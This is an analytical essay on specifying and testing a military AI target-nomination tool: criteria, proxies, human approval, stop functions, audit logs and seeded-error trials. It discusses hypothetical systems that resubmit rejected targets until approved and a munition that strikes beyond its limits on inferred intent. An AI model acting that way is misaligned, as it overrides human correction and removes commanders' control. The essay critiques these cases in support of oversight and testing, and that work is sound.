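Software that learns from labelled examples has no written definition of a launcher. If photographers took most of the launcher pictures at dawn, it may have learned to detect long shadows instead. The DILEMA project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2023), by researchers in law, ethics and computer science, calls for people to define precise criteria, in line with international law, for identifying human targets. Precise criteria would also be useful for identifying vehicles and buildings.

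The software can detect parts, such as a launch rail, a tube or a stabilising leg, while people write the rule that combines them. The rule might be "a truck carrying at least one launch rail or tube, visible in two images taken at different times". A lawyer can read that rule, a commander can dispute it and an officer can sign it. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* against leaving such choices to whoever writes the code. Decisions about how a moral value should affect the system's behaviour should be made at the design stage, before developers start coding.

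The written rule will miss a launcher under a tarpaulin, which a learned score might have caught. Staff can also easily weaken the rule by wording it broadly ("a vehicle associated with launch activity"), or by keeping the wording and lowering the confidence at which the software counts something as a rail. At 90% the software may find mostly rails, but at 50% it may also count irrigation pipes. The threshold is part of the criterion, so whoever signs the criterion needs to sign the threshold too.

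### No proxy alone for military status

A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something the sensors cannot observe. Age, sex, location and contacts are tempting proxies for membership of an armed group because they are easy to record and correlate with it. Suppose that 500 of the town's 100,000 people are fighters, all of them men aged 16 to 45, and that 20,000 residents are men of that age. A random resident has a 0.5% chance of being a fighter, and a random man of that age has a 2.5% chance, which is five times higher. A system that classified every man of that age as a fighter would still be wrong about 39 out of 40 of them.

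Adding more proxies helps less than it seems to. The mechanic's suspicious calls and journeys all come from his job, so together they show little more than that he repairs cars.

The ministry has already forbidden the tool to score people, but scores for vehicles and buildings can still serve as proxies for scoring the people who use them. A truck with four young men in the cab may score higher than the same truck with a family in it. Deleting age from the data doesn't solve this, because a model could learn that past command posts had motorbikes parked outside at night, and in this town most motorbike riders may be young men.

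An inspector can look for hidden proxies by editing the evidence. If the inspector digitally erases the launch rail from an image and the software still flags the truck, the flag was based on something else. The inspector can then keep the rail and change the passengers or the street, which should make little difference. The requirement includes the word "alone" because location can be useful when combined with other evidence. For example, a truck beside a launch site two minutes after a launch is worth examining. But a unit can use that word to get around the rule by adding a token military feature to every file, such as "possible antenna" in a town where every roof has one.

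If the army complies honestly, it will have to pass up some real targets, because sensors may detect nothing about a well-hidden launcher except its location and who is near it.

### Uncertainty and contrary evidence

The AutoPractices Project suggests that targeting software show reviewers the combination of data points that led it to pick a target. Those data points only support the nomination, and reviewers also need to see any evidence against it. Software built to find launchers won't search for that evidence by default, so it would have to run a second search for innocent explanations. If it flagged a truck as a launcher, for example, it could trace the truck back through a week of video to check whether it spends its mornings at a produce market.

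Doctors have a similar complaint about software that helps with clinical decisions. An interview study with physicians is titled *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*.

The second search takes computing time and fills the screen. AutoPractices' contributors describe a trade-off between giving people enough information and overloading them, and think that small layout choices can have "domino effects". It seems a fair compromise for the first screen to show the three strongest items on each side, with the rest one click away. Any confidence figure on that screen has to match the software's real error rate.

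A box labelled "contrary evidence" nominally satisfies the requirement even if it always reads "none found" because nobody connected it to the market video. Inspectors can test for this by planting contrary evidence in a set of test files and counting how often it reaches the first screen.

### Source data open to the reviewer

The rewritten requirement at the start of this section deals with video. Intercepts and informants' reports are harder to cover, because a reviewer may lack the security clearance to read them, and a supplier may treat part of its analysis as a trade secret. In either case, the reviewer sees a link on the screen but can't open the material.

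Under a strict rule, evidence the reviewer cannot open would not count towards the nomination, but this would waste some good intelligence. The army could soften the rule by letting a colleague with clearance read that evidence, answer the reviewer's questions and sign for the answers.

When a language model summarises twelve intelligence reports in one paragraph, a sentence in the summary may draw on three of them or on none. The summary also tends to leave out doubt, so "A neighbour thought she saw men carrying tubes, or perhaps pipes" can become "a witness reported tubes". If two of the reports merely repeat a third, the summary may mention "multiple sources". If a second program then summarises that summary, it may leave out the witness altogether.

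The usual remedy is to link each sentence to a source. This helps, but the link shows only the stated source, not how the model produced the sentence. The model may cite a real report that does not support the sentence, or link to the whole of a 60-page document. Designers should therefore be required to link each sentence to the exact passage, and inspectors should read a sample of passages to check whether they support the sentences. Omissions are harder to catch because links don't reveal missing facts. Testers can look for them by adding a passage that clears the target to the file and checking whether the summary keeps it.

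A model can summarize the same file differently each time it runs. To trace a decision later, an army has to save the summary the reviewer read, the documents it was based on and the version of the model. If a file is only four pages long, the reviewer would do better to read the file itself instead of a summary.

### Civilians and protected persons on the screen

A tool that searches for launchers will draw a box around the launcher and leave everything else as background. The law requires the commander to consider that background, including who is nearby, whether there is a clinic or a school, and whether anyone beside the launcher is wounded or has raised his hands. The design requirement should be that the software displays these people and places and when a sensor last detected them.

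The display should show "not observed" until someone has looked for people. A zero can mean that nobody is there or that nobody has looked, and a drone cannot see families asleep under a roof. Software that shows a zero in both cases meets the written requirement but misleads the commander.

More detectors produce more false warnings, and in a crowded town staff may learn to ignore them. The requirement also conflicts with the limits on data. To know exactly who lives above the command post, the army would need the kind of register that the intelligence staff wanted for scoring people. It can estimate harm from a count of residents by building and time of day, without names. But a count gives the commander little sense of the residents as people, so the wording matters. "About four families, usually asleep by ten" is as easy to store as "CIV: 14" and harder to skim past.

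### No default approval

If an unanswered nomination moves forward by default after five minutes, the software is in effect approving targets whenever the reviewer is busy. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that including a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The requirement should be that a nomination lapses unless a reviewer and then a commander each approve it individually, even though some launchers will drive away before both have done so.

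Designers can follow this rule and still bias the decision toward approval. Approval might take one click while rejection takes a 200-word explanation. One nomination might cover forty buildings. The system might nominate a rejected truck again an hour later under a new number, and keep doing so until a tired reviewer approves it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, insist that a person's choice must shape the outcome, and that a system which overrules human corrections undermines control. Inspectors can reject a batch of nominations and check whether the system resubmits any without new evidence.

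### A working stop function

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier reviews that found definitions of human control usually include an effective way to intervene. The operator must be able to change the system's settings, switch it off or prevent an attack on a particular target, and must have time to understand the situation first.

The ministry's tool does not fire weapons, so stopping means withdrawing a nomination. By the time a reviewer recognises the irrigation pipe, the truck may already be in a strike plan on another computer, and deleting it from the tool will not protect the farmer. The withdrawal has to reach everyone who holds the nomination, and they have to acknowledge it. If a crew needs four minutes from order to release, a message that takes five will arrive too late. Staff must also be able to suspend a whole category, for instance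 if the software starts flagging milk tankers.

If anyone can stop the tool, an intruder can stop it to blind the army during an attack. One answer is to let any reviewer or commander suspend the tool but require a senior officer to restart it.

If this requirement fails, the most likely reason is that nobody dares to press a working stop button because the unit no longer knows how to find targets without the software. The AutoPractices Project asks planners to consider early on whether routine use will erode people's skills. An exercise in which someone stops the tool without warning and the staff work by hand for six hours would show whether this has happened.

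### Tamper-evident records

The toolkit proposes collecting information during use, as "black boxes" do in civil aviation. For a targeting tool, that means recording what the reviewer saw as well as which button they pressed, because an investigator cannot judge an approval without knowing what was on the screen.

Tamper-evident records reveal changes but do not prevent them. For each entry, the software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the entry. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 212, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 213. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the system should send the latest hash to an outside inspectorate every hour. The inspectorate can then detect changes without reading any secrets.

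Such a log needs a lot of storage, and an enemy would have good reason to steal it. It also doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. A unit can complete every entry by giving "meets criteria" as the reason, while discussing its actual reasons by phone.

### Meaningful human control

A list of design requirements like this one needs an idea of what the requirements are for, and the best-known such idea is "meaningful human control." According to Liu and Xu, the group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, and states and scholars still haven't agreed on a definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it by adapting a philosophical theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing.

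A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The ministry's tool should drop a nomination when the rail turns out to be a pipe, and the driver's home district should not affect the result. Erasing the rail from an image to see whether the nomination changes is in effect a tracking test.

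Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and what is morally at stake, and the system's behaviour must be traceable to that understanding. An army fails this condition if the engineer knows the error rates and the lawyer knows the law, but nobody knows both.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the conditions into four properties that designers can work on:

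- The system has an explicit domain that covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not what people ought to use it for. The ministry's tool could score people, and the ministry has decided that it ought not to.
- People and software represent the situation in compatible ways.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system, which rules out blaming a reviewer who had eight seconds.
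- Explicit links connect what the software does to people who know that they are morally responsible.

They work these out for automated cars and for software that screens job applicants, so nobody should take them as tested in war.

Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. The commander wants the command post destroyed, but the families above it have their own reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an argument that the relevant reasons are the ones people ought to act on, rather than whatever motivates the user. It adds that a system can track near-term reasons perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. For example, a tool might find launchers exactly as ordered while the campaign drives out the townspeople it was meant to protect.

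### Socio-technical design

In value-sensitive design, designers start with the people a technology affects, identify which of their values are at stake, and turn those values into requirements. Heijnen and colleagues build this method into a cycle for military AI with four connected loops: governance, design, development and operation. Their example is a base under attack from car bombs disguised as ordinary traffic. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a vehicle near the gate, where bystanders may be standing. A weapon review comes first and leads to requirements for the operator's screen and for what the guns do when something fails. Once the guns are in use, incidents feed back into training, design and sometimes the rules.

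The approach also includes controls outside the software. Heijnen and colleagues list fencing off the area where a system works and banning it from towns as methods, alongside choosing training data. A fence may well protect bystanders at a gate better than an improved classifier would. Heijnen and colleagues also point to the neglected stage between development and use, when staff configure a system for a particular place. In the ministry's case, somebody sets the threshold at this stage.

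They acknowledge that taking part requires time and money, that participants may fear being co-opted, and that people struggle to put their values into words. They count citizens in the area of operations among the groups designers are not used to consulting. The ministry cannot show the town its target criteria, because the armed group would hear of them within a day. The ministry could instead ask farmers and mechanics elsewhere in the country what they own that looks like a launcher from above.

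### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace human control with human command. They argue that control assumes micro-management, depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that makes autonomy worthwhile. They would apply "mission command", which Western armies already practise, to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose.

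The chapter's fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it afterwards. The chapter presents this as mission command working well.

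An autonomous ambulance can probably be allowed to act on what it infers its commander would want, but a weapon needs some limits that it cannot relax by appealing to the commander's intent. For example, a munition ordered to search a 5-kilometre area for launchers might lose its radio link, detect a launcher 300 metres outside the boundary, beside a clinic, and infer that the commander would want it destroyed. Approval after the strike would be worthless. Losing contact should narrow what a weapon may do.

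The complaint about micro-management is also overstated. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control need not mean steering the machine by hand, and people can meet the tracking and tracing requirements largely through choices they make before an operation. In reply to worries about responsibility, they correctly note that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a system, but tracing also requires that someone in the chain understood what they were deploying.

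Their proposal includes one practice worth copying, which is to write down the machine's purpose and limits before it starts. The AutoPractices Project and the DILEMA project prefer the term "human agency", partly because designers exercise it too. For a buyer, the term matters less than whether an inspector can fail a product that doesn't meet the requirement. Tracking and tracing are the requirements best suited to such inspection, and Heijnen's loops are a sensible way to keep the list of requirements up to date.

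### An example specification

The specification below is this reference's own illustration for the invented tool. No army or standards body has adopted it, and a real ministry would have to justify its own figures. Requirement 3, for example, tolerates 5 failures in 200, so whoever signs the specification accepts that about one flag in forty might remain after its only military feature has gone.

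| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | The supplier shall train the software on lawfully held images that include local civilian vehicles resembling launchers. The system shall hold no personal phone records or face images. | An inspector traces 200 random training items. Each has a known source and a legal basis. |
| 2. Criteria | The software shall nominate only vehicles and buildings that meet a written criterion. A named officer shall sign the criterion and its threshold after legal advice. | The inspector tries to change either without a new signature. The software refuses. |
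| 3. Proxies | No nomination shall rest on age, sex, location or contacts alone. | The inspector erases the military features from 200 flagged objects. The software drops at least 195. |
| 4. Contrary evidence | The first screen shall show the software's uncertainty and the strongest evidence against the nomination, as prominently as the evidence for it. | The inspector plants contrary evidence in 100 files. It reaches the first screen in at least 95. |
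| 5. Sources | The reviewer shall identify the object from original data that opens within 10 seconds. Each sentence of a generated summary shall link to an exact passage. | At least 98 of 100 files open in time. At least 198 of 200 sampled passages support their sentences. |
| 6. Civilians | The screen shall show civilians, protected places and people out of the fight near the object, with the time of the last observation. | In 50 staged scenes, the software never shows an unobserved area as empty. |
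| 7. Approval | A nomination shall lapse after 60 minutes unless a reviewer and a commander each approve it individually. | The inspector ignores 100 nominations and rejects 100 more. All the ignored ones lapse, and no rejected one returns without new evidence. |
| 8. Stop | Any reviewer or commander shall be able to withdraw a nomination or suspend the tool. Every unit holding the nomination shall receive the order within 30 seconds. | The inspector stops the tool unannounced in an exercise with jamming. Crews that cannot confirm a nomination hold fire. |
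| 9. Records | The system shall record what each reviewer saw, wrote and decided, and shall send a hash of the log to the inspectorate every hour. | A technician secretly alters or deletes ten entries. The inspector finds all ten. |
| 10. Changes | The software shall not learn during operations, and the army shall install no update without a new approval. | The inspector compares the hash of the software in the field with that of the approved version. They match. |

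## Testing the system together with its users

The ministry's tool could pass every test in the example specification and still report a farmer's truck to the commander as a launcher, because none of those tests checks whether a reviewer who opens the video will notice the irrigation pipe. To find out, the ministry has to test the software together with its users.

### Why software tests are not enough

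Many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), the record of a session at the Seoul summit, notes that testers generally don't check whether the person succeeds. Testers also tend to overlook cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

Helmer and colleagues argue that an AI that is right 90% of the time may be more reliable in practice than one that is right 95% of the time, if people are better at correcting it. In 1,000 nominations, the more accurate system makes 50 errors, and if its screen hides the evidence, reviewers might catch only 5 of them, leaving 45. The other system makes 100 errors, but if reviewers catch 80, only 20 remain. A ministry that tested only the software would buy the first system and end up with more errors. The DILEMA project also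 advises against judging people and machines as rivals, because what matters is the decisions they make together.

The ministry also cannot test each part separately and combine the results, because a commander who knows that a reviewer has already approved a file may hardly check it. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong nominations and commanders, tested alone, also catch 80%, only 4% would get past both if commanders checked approved files just as carefully, but nearly 20% would if they hardly checked them.

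*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Once an agent's input comes from another agent, its earlier test results do not reliably predict what it will do, and an error can gain authority each time an agent passes it on. The review covered 240 documented testing practices but did not assess human supervision as a remedy, because that would require evidence from experiments with people, which were outside its scope.

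### From component tests to field exercises

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because they can rule out a bad product before anyone organises an exercise. In component tests, engineers test the recognition software, the summariser and the stop function separately. They can run thousands of images of launchers and farm trucks through the recognition software overnight, but these images often resemble those it was trained on.

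The next tests use data from the intended setting. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that the developers never see. A supplier who had seen the test set could train the system to pass it. The set should include both new and familiar conditions, and allow for faulty inputs. For the ministry's tool, the testers might film the roads around the town themselves at harvest time, when many trucks carry long, thin loads.

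The testers then run simulations with trained reviewers. The reviewers should be people who will do the job, with the same training the army will give them, and they should work a full shift at the real screen. A commander and a legal adviser should also take part. The testers know which nominations are wrong, and they record what each reviewer opens, approves and writes.

Software tests can cover huge numbers of cases, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that for most systems a test team can recruit tens of people at best to take part in tests with users. Nobody has yet validated a way of simulating reviewers instead. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, recommends designing experiments statistically to get as much information as possible from the few trials available. For instance, testers could vary darkness, workload and missing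 data together according to a plan, instead of running a separate trial for each.

Field exercises then add real drones, moving trucks, jammed radios and tired staff. They are the best way to find out whether a withdrawn nomination reaches a crew before the crew fires. But they are expensive, so they produce few trials, and a friendly unit with friendly vehicles usually plays the enemy. DOT&E also relies on simulation because it accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios isn't feasible.

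Testers should be involved long before the first exercise. Helmer and colleagues point out that testing with people traditionally happens late in development, when changes are hard to make. If reviewers miss pipes because the picture on the screen is too small, the ministry would rather learn this from a paper mock-up than from the finished product.

### How many flags are wrong

A few lines of arithmetic show how a tool that sounds accurate can be wrong more often than right, but Helmer and colleagues report that their audience in Seoul listed mathematics among the things it did not want to spend time on.

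Suppose the intelligence staff again ask to score people, this time across a whole province of 1,000,000 inhabitants, 10,000 of whom belong to the armed group. The tool flags 90% of the members and 1% of everyone else. Reviewers then reject 30% of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones.

| | Members | Everyone else | Total | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
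| Flagged by the tool | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| Approved by reviewers | 9,000 | 6,930 | 15,930 | 56% |

Only 48% of the flags are correct, and 44% of the people approved after review are not members. The tool has a low error rate, but it produces many wrong flags because there are 99 non-members for every member. To reduce the share of non-members among the people approved to one in ten, reviewers would have to reject about 90% of the wrong flags while keeping all the correct ones.

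The supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 98.9% of people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 99%. The Department of Defense manual calls for testers to provide two figures that are more useful: precision, the share of flags that are correct (48% here), and recall, the share of actual members that the tool finds (90%).

Precision depends heavily on the proportion of members among the people tested. If the supplier tries the same tool on 1,000 members and 1,000 other people, the tool will flag 900 members and 10 others, so 99% of its flags will be correct. If the province has only 5,000 members, precision there falls to 31%. Testers therefore have to recalculate precision for the real population, but in a war nobody knows how many members it includes.

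The ministry's approved tool, which flags vehicles, faces the same problem. With the same error rates and 20 launchers among 8,000 trucks, it would flag 18 launchers and about 80 other trucks. But reviewers can check a flagged truck by looking at its bed, whereas they can't tell from a phone record whether a man is a fighter. If they reject 76 of the 80 other trucks and approve all 18 launchers, 18 of the 22 approved trucks are launchers. So the case for the vehicle tool depends on how well its reviewers do in tests.

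### What a "correct" flag leaves open

A test counts the tool's output as correct when it matches an answer key that people wrote. If the key counts every member of the armed group as a correct flag, it includes the group's cooks and recruiters, whom the ICRC does not consider lawful targets merely because they are members. Suppose 4,000 of the 9,000 members flagged had no fighting role. On the ICRC's view, only 26% of all the flags would then point to someone the army might be allowed to attack. The key may also come from old intelligence files, in which case the test shows only that the tool can reproduce the analysts' guesses.

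Even a perfect answer key would not show the circumstances on the day of the attack. By then, a fighter may have surrendered or be asleep in a building with four families. An identification test can support a claim that an object is a launcher, but the commander still has to judge whether attacking it would be lawful.

Testers can at least check whether anyone makes that judgement. A simulation should include some target nominations that identify the object correctly but that the commander ought to refuse, such as a launcher without rockets parked under a block of flats. If the staff approve one because the identification was right, they have not judged whether the object should be attacked.

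### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a nomination that testers know is wrong and place among the others to see whether reviewers catch it. The number of seeded errors they need depends on the claim they want the test to support.

If reviewers miss 5% of wrong nominations on average, their chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59. If they catch all 59, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, reviewers have to catch 299 out of 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

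Testers have to fix the number of seeded errors in advance, because a team that starts again after each miss will sooner or later get a clean run by luck. A team that wants to allow for one miss can plan for 93 seeded errors and still support the same 5% limit. Reviewers who missed 5% of the province's 9,900 wrong flags would still approve 495 people who were not members.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Repeated trials by one reviewer are not independent. A reviewer who grew up on a farm may catch every irrigation pipe, but 59 catches by that person are weak evidence that a colleague from the city would do as well. A reviewer who doesn't know what a milk tanker looks like will miss it every time. The same problem arises if the testers use 59 pictures of the same pipe.

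Suppose ten reviewers each see 30 seeded errors and catch all 300. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per reviewer and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar each reviewer's results are to one another. With a ρ of 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 44 independent ones, which support a miss rate below about 7%. The testers would have to take ρ from earlier trials, because they can't estimate it from a perfect score. Richard and colleagues warn that, with software agents too, testers who treat related errors as independent will understate their uncertainty.

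Counting each reviewer only once avoids the problem but requires many reviewers. If 30 reviewers each see one seeded error and all of them catch it, the result only supports a miss rate below about 10%. A ministry therefore can't show with tens of participants that its reviewers almost never miss an error.

Reviewers can also pass the test without reviewing well. One who rejects everything will catch all 59 errors, so the test must also count the real launchers that each reviewer rejects. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors that are too crude or appear too regularly. The best seeded errors are mistakes the software has actually made, on footage the reviewers haven't seen, but even these cover only the kinds of mistake somebody has already noticed.

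Some of the testing could continue during real operations, with test files mixed in among the real ones and reviewers not told which are which. If each reviewer handles 20 nominations per shift and one of them contains a deliberate error, ten reviewers working every day would need 30 days to see 299 such errors, and the tests would take up 5% of their time. The danger is that somebody attacks a truck shown in a test file. Each test file therefore needs a marker, hidden from the reviewer, that stops the file before it reaches the commander. The files should also use old footage and coordinates where nobody lives.

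### Errors that fall on one group

A tool's error rate can be low on average but much higher for some people. Suppose 100,000 of the province's non-members are herders, who travel at odd hours and share phones. The tool could wrongly flag 5,450 of the herders and 4,450 of the other 890,000 non-members and still have an overall error rate of 1%. A herder would be about eleven times as likely as another non-member to be put on the list by mistake.

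Testers should report errors separately by sex, age, ethnicity, district and any other grouping that the tool might treat differently. For a tool that flags vehicles, the groups might be farmers, water carriers and ambulance crews. The reviewers need the same testing, since they may look harder for an innocent explanation when the suspect comes from their own part of the country. Testers can give different reviewers the same file with only the district changed and compare how many approve each version.

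To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5% in each of six groups, the testers need 59 independent seeded errors per group, or 354 in all. They also need to know who belongs to which group, which is the kind of personal data that the ministry has kept out of the tool. The test team could collect it from volunteers and store it where neither the tool's operators nor the supplier can reach it. There may never be enough cases for very small groups, and if so, the test report should state that their error rate is unknown.

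### Surrender and wounds

A target nomination can become wrong after everyone has approved it. In one possible exercise, the commander approves a strike on a launcher, and two minutes later the video shows the crew climbing out with their hands up. In another, the video shows a crew member lying still beside the wheel. The launcher is still a military objective, but attacking it could now kill people the law protects. The testers record how often somebody notices the change, how long it takes, and whether the order to hold fire arrives in time.

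They should repeat these scenes from different angles, at night and through smoke. On a thermal camera, a man with raised hands may look much like a man carrying something on his shoulder. If reviewers can't tell the difference, more training won't help, and the ministry has to restrict how the army uses that camera. Actors can only approximate real surrenders, because they know which signals the testers expect, and frightened people surrender in many ways.

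### Poor sensors, deception and haste

Sensors fail, and the Department of Defense manual recommends simulations as a safe way to explore how a system behaves when they do. For the ministry's tool, testers could cut the video feed that would have shown the truck at the produce market. The software should report that the video is missing, and the reviewer should wait for it or reject the nomination. Scoring that rewards quick decisions would penalize this as a delay, so testers have to count "not enough evidence" as a right answer.

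The enemy will also try to mislead the tool. The manual requires tests against data poisoning and against evasion, which means deceiving the finished system. Testers could give a team playing the enemy a week, a small budget and a copy of the target criteria. The team would probably build a wooden launcher to draw fire. It might also weld a rail onto a bus to make it look like a launcher, because an armed group can gain from a strike that kills civilians. Such a test would miss any trick the team didn't think of, and a real enemy would have more than a week to come up with one.

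To measure the effect of time pressure, testers can give comparable groups of reviewers the same mixture of nominations at 20, 60 and 120 per shift. The workload at which reviewers begin to miss more seeded errors is a much better basis for a limit than the operations staff's preferred figure. Richard and colleagues cite research on remote supervision in which the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people took over from a machine, often ahead of experience. They also describe a system that reassigns tasks continuously, so that officers have the least time to intervene in the busiest periods, a problem that an exercise held on a quiet day would not reveal.

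### Can a test detect dehumanization?

Testers could easily use a simulation to run the comparison suggested earlier, in which reviewers see the same score with stronger or weaker evidence. They could also vary how the screen presents the people near a target. Half the reviewers would see "CIV: 14" and the other half "about four families, usually asleep by ten", with the same facts in the rest of the file. If the first group approves more strikes, or asks fewer questions about timing, the wording is affecting decisions it shouldn't affect.

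The same exercise can check for two of the warning signs described earlier: reviewers who remember only a score, and written reasons that leave out what the person did.

These measures are weak, and a standard should treat them only as warning signs. They detect inattention, which may come from tiredness or a bad screen as easily as from a low view of the victim. A reviewer can also remember every detail of a man's life and feel nothing for him. There is no correct approval rate to compare with, because fewer approvals might only mean reviewers are more nervous. Reviewers will also write humane phrases once they know that testers are counting them.

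Surveys have the same problem. DOT&E says that they are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and it wants them designed scientifically. Operators have little reason to hide that they are tired, but they may not notice that they have stopped seeing the names on a list as people, and if they do notice, they have good reason to hide it.

### Retesting after changes

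Test results apply to a particular software version, group of reviewers and place. A new model is an obvious reason to test again, but a new screen layout can matter just as much to the reviewers. Even a more accurate model can cause problems at first, because its mistakes differ from the ones reviewers have learned to spot. The manual also tells testers to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to run on other equipment, since the version in the field then differs slightly from the one that passed.

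An AI system's behaviour can change even when its software doesn't. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. The officer coming on duty inherits the agent's observations and its guesses, with nothing to tell them apart. The information the agent has stored has changed its behaviour, but its version number is the same, so nothing triggers a new test. In the ministry's case, a summariser that retained information from old files might present last week's speculation about the mechanic's garage as established fact. Its memory would have to be erased between files or included in the tests.

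Before testers credit an update with an improvement, they need to know how much results vary between runs of the same unchanged system. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

They suggest that evidence should come with expiry conditions and that someone should be responsible for whatever remains uncertain. For the invented tool, the rule might read:

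> The test results expire after 90 days, or immediately if anyone changes the model, the threshold, the screen or a data source, or moves the tool to a new area. The head of the test team shall decide which tests to repeat and shall record the reasons. No nomination from the tool may reach a commander until the tool has passed those tests.

A unit that likes the tool will find ways to avoid retesting, such as calling a new threshold a "display setting" or asking for one short extension after another. But the unit may also have a fair complaint, because if the enemy changes its trucks every month, slow retests could keep a useful tool out of service for most of the war. The test team therefore needs a short set of tests that it can run near the front in a day or two, before running the full set.

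### What current guidance requires

The US Department of Defense manual is detailed and covers much of what this section recommends. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's behaviour and recognise when it is not working properly. Programmes also need a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for retesting it. However, the manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. It will cover them once test procedures have matured. For now, this excludes language models like the one US forces reportedly used against Iran.

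The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers change the components quickly. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and using formal methods (mathematical proofs about what software can and cannot do). Engineers might be able to prove that the tool never forwards a nomination without a reviewer's record, but they can't prove that the reviewer was paying attention. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. The Department of Defense (2025) has also published a separate guidebook for autonomous systems.

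GAO, the US Congress's audit office, similarly wanted the department to revise its policies so that testers help to plan purchases, testing happens in repeated rounds, and users contribute throughout. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would re-examine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, so the present rules may change.

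Outside government, The AutoPractices Project's *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with experts, calls for testing the user interface and identifying a system's known limitations before use. People in the field still don't agree on what human-centred testing includes. Most of the audience at the Seoul session thought it meant testing AI with its operators in the intended setting, but more disagreed than agreed that it meant measuring human performance, even though testing AI with its operators seems to require this.

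### Testing in combat

Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and in practice are testing it on the battlefield. It considers this a legal as well as a safety problem, because the law requires attackers to anticipate the effects of their weapons and methods, and they can't do so with a tool whose behaviour nobody has established. Withdrawing a bad system later is not enough, because by then it has already done harm. Human Rights Watch welcomes gradual improvement, but not through experiments on real people. It adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

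The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, takes nearly the opposite view in its AI strategy of 9 January. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A new board can waive non-statutory requirements, presumably including parts of the test manual. The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. Units are to try them in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

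There are serious reasons to field military AI quickly. Delay also leads to deaths, including those of civilians whom a better tool might have spared. An enemy that changes its methods every few weeks can make a six-month test outdated before it ends, and some faults appear only in real use. Even people who favour careful testing accept part of this argument. Helmer and colleagues expect that testers will sometimes have to work quickly and in the theatre of war, and Richard and colleagues think that some evidence about AI agents can only come from using them in service.

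But learning from use depends on finding out about mistakes. Somebody will complain if a delivery program sends a crate to the wrong base, but if a strike kills a farmer and the damage assessment records a destroyed launcher, the strike counts as a success. The strategy calls for figures on how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, but these would not necessarily reveal the farmer's death. The strategy's pace also leaves little time for tests with people. The trial of 299 seeded errors described above would take about as long as the strategy allows for putting a new model into service, so the next model could arrive before the reviewers had finished with the last one.

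In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that scan intelligence and offer commanders options. It committed itself to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", as Richard and colleagues report, but Agent Network is also one of the projects that the January strategy set up to show how fast the department could move. Both commitments could be sincere, but when a deadline approaches, speed will usually take priority because somebody measures it every month.

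Human Rights Watch's position also has a difficulty. The organization acknowledges that tests only partly show how an AI system will behave, so some faults will always be discovered in war. The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so the officials who accept the results have to decide.

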